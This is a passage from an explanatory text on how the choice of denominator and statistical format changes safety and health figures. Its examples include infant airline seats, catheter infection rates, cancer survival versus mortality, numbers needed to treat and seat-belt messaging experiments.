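Another reason for doubt is how much safer the other roads would have had to become. If rural interstates had 9% of deaths, a 35% increase there would add about 3% to the statewide total. For the total to still fall by 3.4% to 5.1%, deaths on all other roads would have to drop by about 7% to 9%, assuming the same amount of traffic. That seems a lot to expect from moving some patrols and drivers. Lave and Elias were right to study the whole network, but there is only weak evidence that the new limit made the rest of it safer.

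### Child seats on aircraft

American rules allow a child under two to fly on an adult's lap. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, has called for compulsory restraints for small children. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which makes the rules, agrees that infants are safer in child seats but objects that parents who had to buy an extra ticket might drive instead.

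Newman, Johnston and Grossman (2003), in *Effects and Costs of Requiring Child-Restraint Systems for Young Children*, estimated how many families would have to switch from flying to driving before a rule requiring child restraints on planes caused more deaths than it prevented. Children under two boarded American flights about 6.5 million times a year. At the average rate of 27.7 deaths per 100 million boardings, about 1.8 of these children would die each year.

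A child seat might help only in crashes with survivors, which accounted for 30% of airline deaths. That leaves 0.54 deaths a year. Newman and colleagues assumed that in such a crash, an infant in a child seat has half the average passenger's risk of death, while an infant on a lap has 1.25 times the average. The seats would prevent (1.25 − 0.5) × 0.54, or about 0.4 deaths a year. Less and more favorable assumptions gave a range from 0.05 to 1.6.

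They assumed that a family of three would drive an extra 300 miles for each flight it gave up. They set these families' risk per mile at 30% of the average, since the drivers would probably be about 30 years old and sober. Adjusted for the number of people in the car, this comes to about 2.0 road deaths per million flights given up. Not flying would avoid about 0.8 deaths, for a net increase of 1.2. The seats save about 0.06 lives per million infant boardings, so total deaths start to rise when about one family in twenty switches to driving. In the full model, the threshold is 5.4%.

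The threshold rises to about 13% if the extra drive is 200 miles, and falls to about 1% if the families have the average risk per mile. For trips under about 135 miles, driving is safer than flying in this model, because the danger of a flight depends little on its length.

Even if nobody switched to driving, the rule would be expensive. Every dollar it added to the cost of a child's round trip would add $6.4 million to the cost of preventing one death. At $200 per round trip, preventing one death would cost about $1.3 billion, hundreds of times HSE's benchmark of about £1 million.

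The FAA had made a similar argument in a 1995 report to Congress, which estimated that compulsory seats would save about five infants over ten years but increase total deaths by 82. In *Child Restraint Systems* (2005), the agency abandoned plans for a possible rule, citing that report, a 1999 government study and the work of Newman and colleagues. Most of the roughly 150 public comments had supported compulsory seats.

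FAA's *Update of Safety Benefits & Tradeoffs* (2011) estimated that requiring families to buy seats for infants would cause 72 more road deaths over ten years and save at most one infant. The agency calculated that the extra seat would raise the average family's fares by 45%. It assumed that a third of families would then drive instead of fly on trips under 500 miles, with smaller shares for longer trips. Overall, 14% would switch to driving, adding 6.4 billion vehicle miles at 11.3 deaths per billion miles.

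The 14% figure is an informed guess, since the FAA had no direct measurements of how many families would switch. But flying had become much safer since the period Newman and colleagues studied, so child seats could prevent fewer deaths. The FAA gave a recent rate of 0.3 deaths per 100 million occupants. Even at ten times that rate, the threshold in Newman's model would be well below 1% if its other inputs stayed the same, so the FAA's conclusion doesn't depend on its exact estimate.

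In *Analysis of Diversion to Automobile* (2004), the NTSB's staff rejected the argument. They looked at periods when Americans flew less, including after the September 11 attacks. From 2000 to 2002, the number of airline passengers fell by 8.3%, or about 56 million, while the number of children under five who died in road vehicles fell by 12.4%.

This is weak evidence against the FAA. If all 56 million passengers had driven 300 miles instead, at the average risk and occupancy that Newman and colleagues used, about 160 more people would have died. That is half a percent of annual deaths in passenger vehicles, and ordinary year-to-year changes could easily hide it. The NTSB itself thought that child restraints in cars had contributed to the fall in young children's deaths.

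The NTSB's staff also objected on principle. They argued that airlines make passengers stow their bags for takeoff but let them hold a child of the same weight, and that nobody would propose exempting people over 80 from wearing seat belts. This is a good argument for restraining every infant on a plane, but it doesn't apply to the FAA's concern about infants whose parents decide to drive. The earlier break-even formula treated all exposure as equally risky. Here the rule moves some people to driving, which is more dangerous, so even a small shift can outweigh the benefit.

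The estimates are an argument against making parents pay for an extra plane seat, not against child seats themselves. Newman and colleagues note that the FAA modeled letting families use an adjacent seat for free whenever the flight wasn't full, and found this far better than a compulsory rule.

### Deaths per mile and deaths per head

The psychologist Gerald Wilde argues that injury prevention should aim to reduce deaths per head of population. He thinks deaths per mile are a poor test of road safety, just as deaths per pistol or per kilometer of rope would be a poor test of suicide prevention. Under the earlier formula for total harm, growth in driving can cancel out a lower death rate per mile.

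Evans (2004) reports in *Overview of traffic fatalities* that US road deaths per unit of distance fell by 94% between 1921 and 2002. At the 1921 rate, the distance driven in 2002 would have led to more than half a million deaths instead of just over 40,000. The difference is not a count of lives saved, because Americans could hardly have driven that much on such dangerous roads.

The main reply to Wilde is that people benefit from traveling. If deaths per head were the only test, banning cars would look like an excellent policy even if it left people unable to reach their jobs or families. Wilde's comparison with suicide wrongly treats travel as a denominator with no value of its own, like rope in this context.

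But miles are an imperfect measure of that benefit. Krag points out that in most Western countries, people travel farther than they used to but make about as many trips and spend about as much time traveling. If people now drive farther on similar trips, like the commuters in the earlier example, deaths per trip would be a fairer measure than deaths per mile.

Wilde also makes the stronger claim that people adapt to safer conditions by taking more risks, so injury rates won't improve unless people become less willing to take risks. If that were right, deaths per person should be hard to reduce with better cars and roads, but they have fallen a long way. American road deaths peaked in 1972 at 54,589, or about 26 per 100,000 people. By 2004 the rate was 14.5, even though Americans were driving more. Krag shows that deaths per person also fell in several other countries.

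Emergency medicine and attitudes to drunk driving also changed, so these trends don't prove that engineering was responsible. But together with the air bag studies described earlier, they make it unlikely that drivers cancel out most safety improvements. Wilde's choice of denominator is easier to defend than the theory of behavior behind it, and road safety has improved by that measure.

Government agencies have not settled on a single measure either. In *Research Project #3 Develop common denominators for safety measures*, the US Bureau of Transportation Statistics listed the units used by different safety programs:

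| Program | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Recreational boating and private flying | Number of deaths or injuries |
| Truck safety and federal highways | Number of deaths or injuries |
| Road vehicles and railroads | Rate per vehicle mile |
| Safety of maritime workers | Rate per worker |
| Commercial aviation | Fatal accidents per flight hour |
| Railroad crossings | Rate per product of two vehicle-mile counts |

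Some of these choices follow from a lack of data. The boating and private flying programs had no reliable measure of exposure, while the truck and highway agencies used counts even though they had some exposure data. Other choices suit a particular purpose. Dividing by the number of workers makes it possible to compare sailors with people in other jobs, and the railroad-crossing measure reflects that a collision requires both a train and a road vehicle.

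The Bureau of Transportation Statistics complained that this variety of denominators made it unworkable to compare or combine the figures, and could hide serious risks. It wanted to compare recreational boating with recreational flying, for instance. Hours would work well for that, as Morris later argued for travel in general, but they would be a poor replacement for the measure used at railroad crossings. Each agency would do better to publish a common measure alongside its own.

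### Who travels, and why

All these rates combine crash records with separate estimates of travel, and the two sources rarely describe the same people. Rolison and Moutari note that national data don't show how much the drivers who crashed normally drove. The travel survey that Beck and colleagues used had a response rate of only 41%, so its respondents may have traveled differently from other Americans.

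A low rate may also reflect when and where people choose to travel. American children aged 5 to 14 have a lower death rate per cycle trip than adults, but Beck and colleagues suggest that the children may avoid busy roads and riding at night. Their rate doesn't show how dangerous it would be for them to cycle to school along a highway. Krag cites a Danish study in which people who regularly cycled to work were 28% less likely to die from any cause, after adjustment for age, smoking and other factors. Exercise probably explains part of that difference, but healthy people may also be more willing to cycle.

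It also matters why people change how they travel. Many of the people who stopped flying after September 11 were presumably afraid or had their plans disrupted. Parents facing the price of another ticket might choose differently, so even a precise count of who drove in 2001 would not show how many families would drive because of a child-seat rule. Researchers could ask parents, but Newman and colleagues doubted that the answers would match what families did. They also expected the answers to depend heavily on whether and how the survey quantified the benefits of a child seat.

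## Hospital infection and cancer screening data

### Infections per catheter-day and per patient-day

A urinary catheter is a tube that stays in the bladder to drain it, and bacteria can grow along it and cause an infection. The risk grows each day the tube stays in, so hospitals try to use fewer catheters and remove them sooner. A hospital that succeeds can look worse by the standard measure of catheter infections.

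American hospitals report catheter-associated urinary tract infections to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Under the rules in CDC's *Urinary Tract Infection Events* (2026), staff can count, at the same time each day, the patients who have a catheter, then add up the month's counts to get catheter-days. The standard rate is infections per 1,000 catheter-days. In 2023, acute care hospitals reported more than 17,000 infections over 23 million catheter-days, or about 0.74 per 1,000. The main alternative is infections per 10,000 patient-days, which also counts patients without a catheter.

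Infections per patient-day equal infections per catheter-day multiplied by the share of patient-days with a catheter. If a hospital cuts catheter use without changing the risk per catheter-day, only the patient-day rate falls. But staff can most easily avoid using catheters in patients who are not very ill, so the remaining catheter-days carry a higher average risk, as in the earlier example of routine and difficult uses of a machine.

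In an invented example, a hospital has 10,000 patient-days before a campaign against unnecessary catheters and 10,000 after it. The infection rate is 2 per 1,000 low-risk catheter-days and 10 per 1,000 high-risk catheter-days, and the campaign changes neither rate.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Low-risk catheter-days | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| High-risk catheter-days | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Infections | 18 | 12 |
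| Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.6 | 6.0 |
| Infections per 10,000 patient-days | 18 | 12 |

The campaign prevents a third of the infections, yet the standard rate rises by two thirds.

### Results from hospital programs

Wright, Kharasch and colleagues (2011), in *Reporting Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infections*, compared infection rates at a group of Illinois hospitals before and after an effort to reduce catheter use. The share of patient-days with a catheter fell from 36% to 28%. Infections fell from 28.2 to 23.2 per 10,000 patient-days but rose from 7.79 to 8.28 per 1,000 catheter-days.

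The catheter-day rate showed no improvement, though its rise was small enough to be chance. Wright and colleagues also found that nursing units with larger cuts in catheter use tended to have larger increases in the catheter-day rate. Part of that pattern could be an artifact, because both measures are calculated from catheter-days. A unit that missed some catheters in its later counts would appear to have lower use and a higher infection rate.

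*Dropping the urine culture* (Torres, Lyden and colleagues, 2025) studied a program at a Nebraska hospital that tried to reduce catheter use and restricted urine tests. Infections fell by 40% per catheter-day and by 63% per patient-day. During the COVID-19 pandemic, catheter use fell further and the two rates moved in opposite directions, though neither change in rate was statistically significant.

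*Reducing urinary catheter use in geriatric patients* (Mrziglod, Saydan and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar gap between the two rates on four wards in Berlin, where staff received training and a daily checklist. But there were only 34 infections before the program and 27 during it, and none of the changes in infection rates was statistically significant. Mrziglod and colleagues calculated that they would have needed 13,216 patients, rather than the 3,564 in the study, to confirm the fall in infections per patient.

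The largest of these programs covered 926 hospital units across the United States. *A Program to Prevent Catheter-Associated Urinary Tract Infection in Acute Care* (Saint, Greene and colleagues, 2016) reports that catheter use and infections per catheter-day both fell outside intensive care, while neither changed much within it. The program also taught staff to insert and maintain catheters properly, which may have lowered the risk from the catheters still in use.

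| | Catheter use | Infections per catheter-day | Infections per patient-day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | −22% | +6% | −18% |
| Torres and colleagues, after the program began | −39% | −40% | −63% |
| Torres and colleagues, change during the pandemic | −17% | +13% | −6% |
| Mrziglod and colleagues | −20% | −11% | −29% |
| Saint and colleagues, outside intensive care | −7% | −32% | about −37% |

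The last figure in the table is the product of the changes in the other two columns. None of these programs had a randomized control group, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway. But the difference between the two rates doesn't depend on what caused the improvement. In every row, the patient-day rate looks better because catheter use fell.

Looking only at the catheter-day rate can lead researchers to underrate their own work. Zavalkoff, Korah and Quach (2015), in *Presence of a Physician Safety Champion*, studied a children's intensive care unit in Montreal where one doctor campaigned against unnecessary catheters. Patients had catheters on 39% of days while the doctor was there, compared with 44% before the doctor arrived and during two maternity leaves. The infection rate per catheter-day did not change significantly, and Zavalkoff and colleagues concluded that they had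 not shown any improvement for patients. But if the risk per catheter-day was the same, an 11% cut in catheter use would have prevented about 11% of the infections. With only 52 infections in just over four years, the study could easily have missed a benefit of that size.

The choice of denominator matters much less when catheter use is steady. *Denominator Doesn't Matter* (Horstman, Li and colleagues, 2015) covers 120 hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs, where use of catheters and other devices was fairly stable from 2011 to 2013. Urinary catheter infections fell by 29% when measured per catheter-day and 28% per patient-day. For three kinds of device-related infection, the hospitals' rankings were similar by either measure, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.96. The two rates must move together if the ratio between their denominators is constant, so these findings are consistent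 with the Illinois results.

In current American guidance, *Strategies to prevent catheter-associated urinary tract infections in acute-care hospitals* (2023), Patel, Advani and colleagues advise that patient-days may be the better denominator after a large cut in catheter use or a change in the mix of patients who have catheters. In *The Hospitalist* (2012), Sanjay Saint, who led the study of the national program, had already recommended patient-days for quality-improvement work, warning that a successful program could show a "paradoxical increased rate".

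### The standardized infection ratio

To compare hospitals, CDC divides the number of infections by the number that a statistical model predicts. A result above 1, called the standardized infection ratio, means more infections than predicted. The model adjusts for features such as the type of ward, but it also uses the hospital's actual catheter-days, so when a hospital removes catheters, its predicted number of infections falls too.

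Suppose the model correctly predicted the invented hospital's original 18 infections, giving a ratio of actual to predicted infections of 1. After the campaign, it would apply the old rate of 3.6 per 1,000 to the remaining 2,000 catheter-days and predict 7.2 infections. The hospital had 12, so its ratio would rise to 1.67.

Fakih, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *The case for a population standardized infection ratio (SIR)*, propose predicting infections from the number of catheter-days expected for such a hospital rather than the number it actually had. The invented hospital would then have 12 infections against a predicted 18, a ratio of 0.67. They tested this measure on 84 real hospitals. Of the 15 that used catheters less than predicted but had standard ratios above 1, 7 fell below 1 under the new measure.

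The adjustment can also make a hospital look worse. One hospital had 33 infections when the standard model predicted 52, a ratio of 0.63. But it used catheters 33% more than predicted. At the predicted level of use, the expected number of infections falls to 39, which raises the ratio to 0.84.

These differences can affect a hospital's income. When Fakih and colleagues wrote, infections from urinary catheters and central lines (tubes into large veins) made up 34% of the score that Medicare, the federal health insurance program, used to penalize hospitals. Hospitals got no corresponding reward for using fewer devices. The proposed ratio would give them credit for doing so, but it relies on a second model to predict how many catheters a hospital needs. That model may be wrong for a hospital with unusual patients.

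### The hour of counting

A hospital that uses catheter-days as its denominator still has to decide when to count them. CDC requires manual counts at the same time every day but doesn't specify the time. Donnelly, Wood and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Time of Daily Data Collection*, compared counts at midnight and 11 a.m. over 20 months at a children's hospital in California. The midnight counts added up to 10,234 catheter-days and the morning counts to 15,425. The same nine infections therefore gave a rate of 0.88 per 1,000 catheter-days with the midnight counts and 0.58 with the morning counts, which is about a third lower.

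The morning count was higher mainly because surgeons often have a catheter put in for an early operation and taken out later that day. Some patients also go home in the afternoon. Donnelly and colleagues argue that counting at 11 a.m. is better because it includes more catheters, and their hospital switched to it.

That is a questionable improvement. Under CDC's definition, an infection counts as catheter-associated only if the catheter was in place for more than two consecutive days. A catheter used for a few hours during surgery adds a day to the denominator if it is in place at the 11 a.m. count, but it can't add an infection to the numerator. Donnelly and colleagues acknowledge that such catheters may not represent a full day of risk. They also recommend a fixed hour for all hospitals, which would at least make the rates more comparable. Counting only catheters in place for more than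 two days would match the denominator more closely to the numerator.

### Why catheter-days are still useful

For a patient who needs a catheter, infections per catheter-day are a better measure of infection risk than infections per patient-day. A hospital can also use the catheter-day rate to check how well its staff look after the catheters still in use.

In the invented example, suppose staff become careless during the campaign and the high-risk rate rises from 10 to 14 per 1,000 catheter-days. There would be 16 infections instead of 12, still fewer than the original 18. The patient-day rate would still improve, so managers could not detect the carelessness from it. The overall catheter-day rate would rise to 8.0, but managers would need separate rates for low-risk and high-risk patients to see how much of the rise came from poor care.

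Comparing hospitals by infections per patient-day can also be unfair. A hospital with many major surgery patients will need more catheters than one that mostly treats minor illnesses, and will probably have a higher rate even if its staff do everything right.

Patel and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures together. A hospital with a low infection ratio and high catheter use should probably focus on removing catheters. One with a high ratio and low use may need to improve catheter care, though it may just have sicker patients. Patel and colleagues add that patients with catheters are five times as likely to suffer a noninfectious complication, such as an injury or pain, as an infectious one. Neither infection rate includes those harms, which are another reason to remove unneeded catheters.

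Both rates also depend on what counts as an infection. *Catheter associated urinary tract infections* (Nicolle, 2014) puts the chance of acquiring bacteria in the urine at 3% to 7% for each day with a catheter, but most patients who acquire them never develop symptoms. CDC's protocol gives the same range for the daily risk of an infection, which must be a mistake, since CDC's own national totals imply a risk of less than 0.1%.

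Because bacteria are so common, a feverish patient with a catheter can meet the official definition of an infection even if the fever has another cause. The more urine tests doctors order, the more of these cases they find. The Nebraska program cut urine tests by 55%, so some of the infections it eliminated may never have been real. Torres and colleagues didn't track bloodstream infections or other outcomes that could have shown whether patients were healthier. They do cite earlier studies in which reducing tests did not lead to more bloodstream infections.

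Hospitals can also replace catheters with external devices, but urinary infections in patients who use these devices don't count as catheter-associated. If those infections increase, catheter-associated infections per patient-day could fall while the total number of urinary infections stays the same. Counting all urinary infections per patient-day would better show whether the replacement helped.

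### Cancer survival and mortality

Removing catheters can make a good program look bad because it takes low-risk cases out of the denominator. Cancer screening adds low-risk cases to the denominator of one popular statistic, so even a useless program can look good.

Five-year survival is the share of people diagnosed with a cancer who are still alive five years later. Mortality is the number of people who die of the cancer in a given period divided by the whole population, whether or not they have been diagnosed. Screening changes who gets a diagnosis, so it changes the denominator of the survival rate even if it doesn't help anyone.

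Suppose doctors in a region of one million people diagnose a cancer in 1,000 people with symptoms, and 440 of them are alive five years later. Five-year survival is 44%. The region then introduces a screening test that finds the same 1,000 cancers and another 2,000 tumors that would never have caused any trouble. If all 2,000 of these people survive, 2,440 of the 3,000 patients are alive after five years, and survival is 81%. The same 560 people die, so mortality over the five years is still 56 per 100,000.

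*Overdiagnosis* means finding tumors that would never have caused symptoms or death. In the example, screening harms those 2,000 people if it leads to needless surgery or drugs, but neither survival nor mortality from the cancer would reflect this harm unless the treatment killed them.

Five-year survival can also rise without any overdiagnosis, because screening leads to earlier diagnosis. Someone who is diagnosed from symptoms at 72 and dies of the cancer at 75 doesn't survive for five years after diagnosis. If screening finds the same cancer at 68 and treatment makes no difference, the person still dies at 75 but counts as a five-year survivor. Epidemiologists call this *lead-time bias*.

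Effective screening also raises survival, so a higher survival rate is not evidence that screening has failed. But the artificial increase from finding harmless tumors can be much larger than the real one. In the example, finding 2,000 harmless tumors raises survival by 37 percentage points, to 81%. If the test also prevented 100 of the 560 deaths, mortality would fall by 18%, but survival would rise by less than four more points, to 85%.

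*Are Increasing 5-Year Survival Rates Evidence of Success Against Cancer?* (Welch, Schwartz and Woloshin, 2000) compares changes in five-year survival and mortality for 20 types of solid tumor in the United States between 1950 and 1995. Five-year survival improved for all 20, by between 3 percentage points (pancreatic cancer) and 50 (prostate cancer). Mortality fell for 12 and rose for 8. The change in survival had zero correlation with the change in mortality, but was moderately correlated (0.49) with the change in the number of new diagnoses per head of population.

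We would expect this if much of the improvement in survival came from finding more cancers, or finding them earlier. Treatment may still have improved, because mortality also depends on how many people develop cancer. Smoking, for example, pushed up deaths from lung cancer for much of that period, which could have outweighed the deaths that better treatment prevented. Twenty cancers is also a small sample for estimating a correlation. The results are strong evidence against using a rise in survival as proof of progress, but weaker evidence about how much progress there was.

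For the same reason, a fall in mortality after a country introduces screening doesn't prove that screening caused it. A randomized trial deals with both problems by comparing deaths among everyone offered screening with deaths among everyone in a control group, since extra diagnoses can't change either denominator.

Five-year survival is still useful for some purposes. People newly diagnosed with cancer will want to know the outlook for others with a similar diagnosis, and they can learn little about that from mortality in the whole population. Survival is also a fair way to compare two treatments if researchers randomly assign patients to them after diagnosis, because earlier detection then affects both groups equally.

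### Pooled numbers needed to treat

Even a randomized trial with the right denominator gives an average over people whose risks may be very different, so a single number needed to treat can be wrong for almost all of them.

In Root and Smeeth's statin example, preventing one event over ten years meant treating 500 low-risk patients or 25 high-risk ones. This is equivalent to preventing 2 events per 1,000 low-risk patients and 40 per 1,000 high-risk patients. A trial with equal numbers from each group would show 21 events prevented per 1,000 patients, or a number needed to treat of 48. That would make the drug look about ten times as effective as it is for low-risk patients and about half as effective as it is for high-risk ones.

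The pooled number also depends on whom the researchers recruited. If 90% of the patients were low-risk, it would be 172, and if 90% were high-risk, it would be 28. Two trials of the same drug could therefore seem to disagree even though the drug cut everyone's risk by 20%.

Combining trials of different lengths causes a similar problem. Suissa notes that reviews often report a single number needed to treat from such trials. If a drug prevents one event a year for every 100 patients, the number needed to treat is about 100 after one year and 20 after five. A figure that combines the two doesn't apply to any particular length of treatment.

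A better approach is to apply the relative risk reduction from the combined trials to each patient's own risk over a stated period. This works only if the relative reduction is about the same for everyone, as it seems to be for statins. If it differs between groups, doctors need a separate estimate for each group.

The distinction can determine who should receive a treatment. Suppose a drug has the benefits above but also causes a side effect, as bad as the events it prevents, in 5 of every 1,000 patients over ten years. In the mixed trial, it prevents 21 events per 1,000 patients and causes 5 side effects, so it looks worthwhile for everybody. Among high-risk patients, it prevents 40 events per 1,000 and causes 5 side effects. But among low-risk patients, it prevents only 2 events per 1,000 and causes 5 side effects, so they would be better off without it.

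## Experiments on how the unit sways people's choices

### One trip or 40,000

In the 1970s, few American motorists wore seat belts, even though most knew that belts worked and media campaigns had urged them to buckle up. In *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978) suggested that motorists thought about one trip at a time, and that the danger of a single trip was too small to worry them. Each safe trip then rewarded them for not bothering with the belt.

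They estimated that one car trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury, meaning one whose effects lasted beyond the day of the accident. The average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years. If accidents happen independently and at random, someone who makes that many trips has about a 1% chance of dying in one and a 33% chance of at least one disabling injury.

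Earlier experiments on insurance were part of the reason Slovic and colleagues expected people to ignore small probabilities. In one, players managed an imaginary farm and could insure it against five hazards. Each policy cost $500, slightly more than the average loss it covered. Seventy-three percent of players insured against a one-in-four chance of losing $1,980, but only 33% insured against a 1-in-500 chance of losing $247,500, which would have cost them the farm. Traditional economic theory predicts the reverse, since people can absorb a small loss more easily than a ruinous one. The researchers also found that they could persuade people to insure against rare threats by having them consider a longer period.

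To see whether this would work for seat belts, Slovic and colleagues recruited 79 people, mostly students, through the University of Oregon newspaper and randomly assigned them to read the risks either per trip or over 40,000 trips. Beforehand, the two groups had similar opinions of seat belts and reported similar use.

| | Read risks per trip | Read lifetime risks |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to change their belt use | 10% (4 of 41) | 39% (all expected an increase) |
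| Favored a law requiring belts or air bags | 54% | 78% |

The experiment has a serious flaw, because each group also read an argument that matched its figures, and either the figures or the argument could have produced the difference. The per-trip group read that the risk was so small that belts were "just not necessary" and the effort of wearing one was unlikely to benefit them. The lifetime group read that belts were "quite important" and the effort was likely to benefit them. Two more groups, each given one set of figures without an argument, would have helped to separate the two effects.

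Later in the session, everyone read both sets of figures with both arguments, and 80% found the lifetime version more convincing. That comparison has the same flaw. Slovic and colleagues also warned that the new attitudes might not last or lead anyone to wear a seat belt.

### A test with a hidden observer

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the US road safety agency, funded a larger test. Schwalm and Slovic (1982), in *Development and Test of a Motivational Approach and Materials*, randomly assigned 285 people aged 18 to 23 to eight groups. Four groups saw or heard a mock TV or radio advertisement. In it, an announcer tells drivers that they will make more than 45,000 trips in a lifetime and that one in three drivers will be seriously injured. A fifth group received every version of the advertisement and then phoned in 16 times over the next month to hear it again. The other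 three groups watched crash survivors praising seat belts, watched a film about drunk driving that didn't mention belts, or received no message.

The study showed no one the risk per trip, so it tested whether lifetime figures make a good advertisement, but not whether they work better than per-trip figures.

Participants answered questions about seat belts at the first session and again a month later. At both visits, a parking attendant secretly noted who arrived and left with a belt on. The table's first column is the percentage of people who reported wearing belts more often after a month, minus the percentage who reported wearing them less often. The second is the rise in the percentage wearing a belt from the first arrival to the last departure, with a simple average for the first four groups.

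| | Net increase in reported use | Rise in observed use |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime figures (four groups) | 15 points | 9 points |
| Lifetime figures, repeated for a month | 28 points | 17 points |
| Crash survivors | 6 points | 17 points |
| Drunk driving | 14 points | 19 points |
| No message | −3 points | 24 points |

People who heard the lifetime figures reported wearing seat belts more often, but people who watched the drunk-driving film reported almost the same increase. The group that kept phoning in reported the largest increase. It also heard its message far more often than any other group, so repetition may explain that result better than the lifetime figures do.

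One question, close to the idea behind the advertisement, asked whether the chance of an accident was too small to make belts worth the inconvenience. After a month, the net shift toward disagreeing was 4 percentage points in the four lifetime groups and 12 in the group that kept phoning in, compared with zero in the group that received no message. The differences between groups were not statistically significant. The messages also did not consistently increase support for seat belt laws, although the lifetime version had seemed to do so in 1978.

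The attendant's records are even weaker evidence that the messages worked. Observed belt use rose from 14.4% to 28.5%, but it rose most among people who had received no message. Each group had only about 35 people, so the differences between groups could easily be due to chance.

Schwalm and Slovic suspected that the questionnaire had made people think about belts, or that people had realized why the attendant was there. They then asked 30 other people to drive to the same place and answer questions about video games. Only one arrived wearing a belt, and only that person left wearing one. The attendant's presence alone therefore probably didn't cause the earlier increase, but the seat belt questions may have, perhaps by revealing what the attendant was looking for.

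Schwalm and Slovic found the overall results encouraging, but the results were more encouraging for attitudes than for behavior. Judging by people's reports of their own habits, the advertisements led to an improvement, but the observations don't support that.

### Health budgets and cancer tests

The format of a statistic can also influence people who make decisions for others. Fahey, Griffiths and Peters (1995), in *Evidence Based Purchasing*, asked 182 members of British health authorities how willing they would be to fund breast screening and a rehabilitation program for heart patients. The researchers presented the same trial results as a relative risk reduction, an absolute risk reduction, the proportion of patients who avoided the harm, and the number needed to treat. Members were significantly more willing to fund both programs when the results were given as a relative risk reduction.

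The gap was larger for breast screening, where the outcome is rarer. That makes sense, because a relative reduction doesn't show how rare the outcome is.

A health authority choosing between programs needs to know how many events its money will prevent, so the absolute reduction is more useful than the relative one. The relative figure could lead it to spend too much on rare conditions. But the members were answering a questionnaire, not dividing up a budget, and in a real meeting somebody might have asked how common each condition was.

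Wegwarth, Schwartz and colleagues (2012), in *Do Physicians Understand Cancer Screening Statistics?*, surveyed 412 American primary care doctors about two imaginary screening tests. One raised five-year survival from 68% to 99%. The other cut deaths from cancer from 2 to 1.6 per 1,000 people. Only the drop in deaths is evidence that a test saves lives, since diagnosing cancer earlier and detecting harmless tumors can raise survival rates without preventing any deaths.

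| | Test described by survival | Test described by mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Would definitely recommend it | 69% | 23% |
| Said it saves lives | 80% | 60% |

Each doctor considered both tests, in random order, and the order made no difference. When the doctors learned that the second test raised the number of cancers diagnosed from 27 to 46 per 1,000 people, 62% misread the increase and became more likely to recommend the test. Some or all of the extra cases might be overdiagnosis, which would be a reason for caution.

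The survey is good evidence that many doctors misunderstand survival statistics, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the denominator. Wegwarth and colleagues based both tests on prostate cancer, but took the survival figures from American records for 1975 and 2006 and the mortality figures from a European trial, so the two descriptions didn't give the same result in different units. The survival figures were also much larger. Describing the mortality result as a 20% cut in cancer deaths would have been equally accurate and might have made that test more popular.

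It isn't obvious that the 23% figure was too low, either. A reduction from 2 to 1.6 deaths per 1,000 means screening 2,500 people to prevent one death. The doctors knew the test was free and noninvasive, but some may have worried about unnecessary treatment. Recommending the other test so readily on the basis of survival was the clearer mistake.

### From preferences to blood pressure

The most comprehensive evidence on formats is a review for Cochrane, an organization that summarizes medical research. *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (Akl, Oxman and colleagues, 2011) covered 35 studies with 83 comparisons. On average, people thought a risk reduction was larger, and found it more persuasive, when they saw it in relative rather than absolute terms. Akl and colleagues were unsure whether relative figures helped people make decisions that fit their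 own values, and warned that these figures could mislead.

Akl and colleagues also looked for effects on behavior, but they report that none of the comparisons measured it. Their main database searches ended in October 2007, so the review does not cover later trials.

A more persuasive statistic doesn't always change a decision. A doctor may be more impressed by a one-third reduction in risk than by a number needed to treat of 20, but prescribe the drug in either case. The format matters most for people who are close to undecided. Even a changed decision may not change the outcome, since patients may not take the pills. There is strong evidence that formats affect how people rate a treatment, reasonably good evidence that they can change decisions about hypothetical cases, and much weaker evidence that they affect what people go on to do.

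In *Randomized trial evaluating the framing of cardiovascular risk*, Fahey, Montgomery and Peters (2001) followed 457 real patients aged 60 to 79 with high blood pressure at 20 family practices in Avon, England. They randomly assigned each practice one of two kinds of chart. One gave a patient's five-year risk of a heart attack, stroke or similar event. The other gave the number needed to treat for patients at that level of risk, assuming that drugs cut the risk by a third. For a 15% risk, for example, that number would be 20.

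After a year, average systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two readings) differed between the groups by only 1.0 mmHg, though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 2.3 mmHg in one direction to 4.3 mmHg in the other. The lower reading differed by 0.7 mmHg. At six months, the groups did not differ significantly in how many kinds of blood pressure drug doctors prescribed.

This is evidence against a large difference between these two formats, but it doesn't contradict the surveys. Nobody in the trial was shown a relative risk reduction, the format that most often makes a treatment look better. Fahey, Montgomery and Peters sensibly left it out because all blood pressure drugs cut risk by about a third, so a chart of relative reductions would have shown the same number for every patient.

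The trial was also too small to detect modest effects. The researchers calculated that they would have needed more than 3,000 patients to detect a difference of 2 mmHg. They gave the charts to doctors and nurses but didn't know how much the staff discussed them with patients.

Giving doctors a risk estimate may have little effect on patients' blood pressure, whatever the format. *Impact of provision of cardiovascular disease risk estimates* (2015), a systematic review, found no significant change in blood pressure in the three trials that compared doctors who received estimates with doctors who did not. If the estimates make little difference, changing their format is unlikely to make a large one. Systolic pressure did fall significantly in two trials that gave estimates directly to patients, all of whom had a high cardiovascular risk or raised cholesterol. Patients may therefore be a better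 group for testing whether the format changes behavior.

### Is it a mistake to ignore a tiny risk?

Slovic and colleagues thought that motorists who left their belts off had an understandable reason. People have limited time and attention, and someone who worried about every elevator that might fall or television that might explode would get little else done. Ignoring dangers with probabilities close to zero is a reasonable way to cope.

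Public officials see the same risk across the whole country. Americans made about 163 billion person-trips a year in cars and trucks, so one death per 3.5 million trips meant about 47,000 deaths a year. If a belt halves the risk of death, getting people to wear one on an extra tenth of all trips would save about 2,300 lives a year. Slovic and colleagues wrote that motorists and officials each believed, "with some justice", that their own analysis was correct.

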